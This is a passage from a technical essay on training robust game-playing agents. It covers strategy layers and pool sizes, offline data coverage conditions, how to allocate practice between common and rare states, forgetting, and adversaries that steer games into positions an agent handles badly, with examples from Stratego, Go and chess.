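Experimental evidence for the shape comes from Czarnecki and colleagues, who created about 1,000 agents per game by varying how deeply a program searched, and included some that tried to lose. They found an equilibrium among the agents, grouped the agents that were part of it into a cluster, and repeated this with the rest. In games such as Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, the clusters were largest at medium skill.

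### How large a pool this implies

Suppose strategies fall into layers, and every strategy beats all strategies in lower layers. A trainer keeps a fixed-size pool of agents and repeatedly replaces one with a new agent that beats the whole pool. If the pool contains only rock, training can cycle forever, but if it contains rock, paper and scissors, an agent that beats them all must come from a higher layer.

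If every agent in the pool starts below the widest layer, the pool must be as large as that layer to guarantee progress. Once one agent is above the widest layer, a pool as large as that agent's layer is enough. An agent that starts by imitating strong human players, as AlphaStar's agents did, may therefore need far fewer opponents than one that starts from random play.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

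- The game is a two-player zero-sum game, and the same two strategies always produce the same result.
- Training always finds an agent that beats the entire pool.
- The trainer knows how large the widest layer is, which would require searching the whole game tree.
- Strategies form strict layers.

Off-path mistakes can violate the last assumption. In tic-tac-toe, a player with a flaw can draw with a perfect player that never leads it to that flaw, so the two must share a layer. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also use the clusters, which rank groups of strategies without requiring every member of one group to beat every member of the next. But *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used data from real chess and found that the size of the smallest pool that made training converge did not always match the size of the largest cluster.

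Some games do not have this spinning-top shape. In Blotto, where players divide units among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as skill increases, because the best players have to mix more and more strategies. Kuhn poker shows a similar pattern, so a game with a lot of bluffing may need a large pool even at high skill. StarCraft II produced a spinning top, but the sample consisted of AlphaStar's league. Its early players lost to nearly everyone because later ones had trained to beat them, so the lower part of the shape may come from the training method.

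### Data on one-sided deviations

Research on learning from fixed records of play specifies more exactly which states a learner needs. Cui and Du's condition for finding an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game requires data on every way one player can depart from its equilibrium strategy while the other keeps to its own.

In a game in which two players take turns to make three moves each, with ten options every time, there are a million possible lines of play. Suppose the equilibrium strategies involve no random choices:

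| What the record covers | Lines of play |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 1 |
| Any departure by one player alone | 1,999 |
| Everything | 1,000,000 |

If one player keeps to its strategy, the other can produce 1,000 lines, including the equilibrium line. Both sets of 1,000 include the equilibrium line, so there are 1,999 lines in total. This is a tiny part of the game, but far more than self-play covers once both players have settled on their strategies.

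The amount of data needed depends on how rare these lines are in the record. Cui and Du measure this with a coverage ratio, C\*. It compares how often a one-sided departure would reach each state and action with how often the record contains them, and takes the largest ratio. For games in which players take turns, they prove that the total the players could gain by deviating is at most about

√(C\* × S × H³ / n),

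leaving out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, H is the number of moves in a game and n is the number of recorded games.

If the record spreads its games evenly over the 1,999 lines, C\* is 1,999. If it spreads them evenly over all lines, C\* is a million, and the same guarantee takes 500 times as many games. But a record of only the 1,999 lines is hard to obtain, because the trainer would already have to know the equilibrium. The formula also contains S because the method learns about each state separately, so it gives no useful guarantee for Go. Cui and Du mention concurrent work by Zhong and colleagues, who found a similar one-sided condition for learners that generalise with a linear function.

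The condition does not constrain play in the other 998,001 lines, in which both players have deviated. As in the Stop/Continue game, a learner can find an exact equilibrium and still not have learned the best reply to a mistake. It may also play badly if it takes over after both sides have made mistakes, as they often do in games between people.

### Dividing the budget between common and rare states

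Time spent on rare states leaves less for ordinary play, but the cost can be small. Suppose an agent will meet one kind of position in 99.9% of games and another in 0.1%. It learns about each kind separately, and its error in each falls as 1/√n, where n is now the number of practice games with that kind. With a million games, the trainer could divide them in three ways:

| Aim | Common games | Rare games | Common error | Rare error |
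|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match how often each kind occurs | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.032 |
| Lowest average error | 990,100 | 9,900 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| Lowest worst-case error | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

Average error is lowest when each kind's share of practice is proportional to its frequency raised to the power 2/3. The rare kind then gets about ten times as many games as it would in ordinary self-play, which cuts its error by two thirds and raises the common kind's error by less than half a percent. Some extra practice in rare states can therefore help even if the trainer cares only about average results.

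Protecting against the worst case raises the common error much more, by 41% here. If there were 999 rare kinds instead of one, dividing the games equally would leave only 1,000 for ordinary play, and the common error would be about 32 times as high.

A real network does not learn about each kind separately, so practice with one can help or harm another. In a single run on reduced hardware, Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned set-ups of the Stratego program Ataraxos with uniformly random ones, which cover starting positions as evenly as possible. The program improved much less over time. They attribute this partly to the weakness of random set-ups and partly to the false assumptions the program learned about where its opponents' pieces were. KataGo's ordinary strength also dropped after nine rounds of adversarial training, although other changes to its training may have contributed.

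Random moves hurt an agent's performance during play as well as in training. DeepNash's network gave every action some probability, and Perolat and colleagues found that this caused occasional mistakes. They removed these mistakes by setting low probabilities to zero late in training and again during play. A trainer can therefore use random moves to cover more states during training, then remove them from the deployed agent.

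### Forgetting

An agent can also lose what it learned about rare states. Many programs train on a buffer of recent games and discard older ones. Suppose the buffer holds a million games, and 0.1% of them start from special positions. If the trainer stops adding such games, all 1,000 will be gone after another million games. If ordinary play reaches one of these positions once in ten million games, the buffer will then contain no example about 90% of the time. Training on other positions keeps changing the network, while nothing corrects its play in the special ones.

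Tseng and colleagues kept the old games in their adversarial training, which prevents this, but the results of those games reflect the play of weaker versions of the agent. Storing only the starting positions and playing them out again gives up-to-date results, but permanently takes up a share of the training games. If each kind of position takes 0.1% of games, 100 kinds take 10% and 1,000 kinds take all of them. A trainer with a long list can instead periodically use forced deviations to test the agent on every kind, and resume practice only on those where it has got worse.

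Variety is also hard to recover once it is lost. Ataraxos trained with a gradually shrinking penalty that kept its policy fairly random. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then settled on too few moves. It had trouble learning more and was often easy to exploit.

### When the opponent picks the state

Most states arguably don't matter. An agent's own strategy rules out many of them. In the game with a million lines, an opponent can lead an agent that never varies its play into only 1,000 of them. In many other states, any reasonable move will do.

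Ataraxos trains only on moves that it estimates to be much better or worse than its usual choice. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast, and the program learned more from each game and ended up stronger.

But these judgements of importance come from the agent's own games and estimates. An opponent who chooses its moves after training has ended can look for states that the agent wrongly ignored. Suppose an agent correctly handles all but one of a million kinds of position. If they are all equally common, it fails in one game in a million. An opponent who finds the remaining kind and can steer the game there will win every time. Finding it by testing the kinds in random order, one per game, would take about 500,000 games on average. A person could not play that many, but a program easily could, and one that learns from its attempts should need fewer.

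Pim Niemeijer played 20 games against Ataraxos, knowing that the program would not adapt to him. The games were spread over three weeks so that he could prepare between them, and he earned $100 for each win. Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer still won only one game, which is good evidence of robustness against an expert, though not against a trained adversary.

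An agent is harder for an opponent to steer if it chooses at random between equally good moves. If it picks among four such moves at ten points in a game, an opponent who has memorised one exact line will see that line about once in a million games. Random choice protects the agent much less if it misjudges a whole kind of position, because the opponent can reach such positions by many routes.
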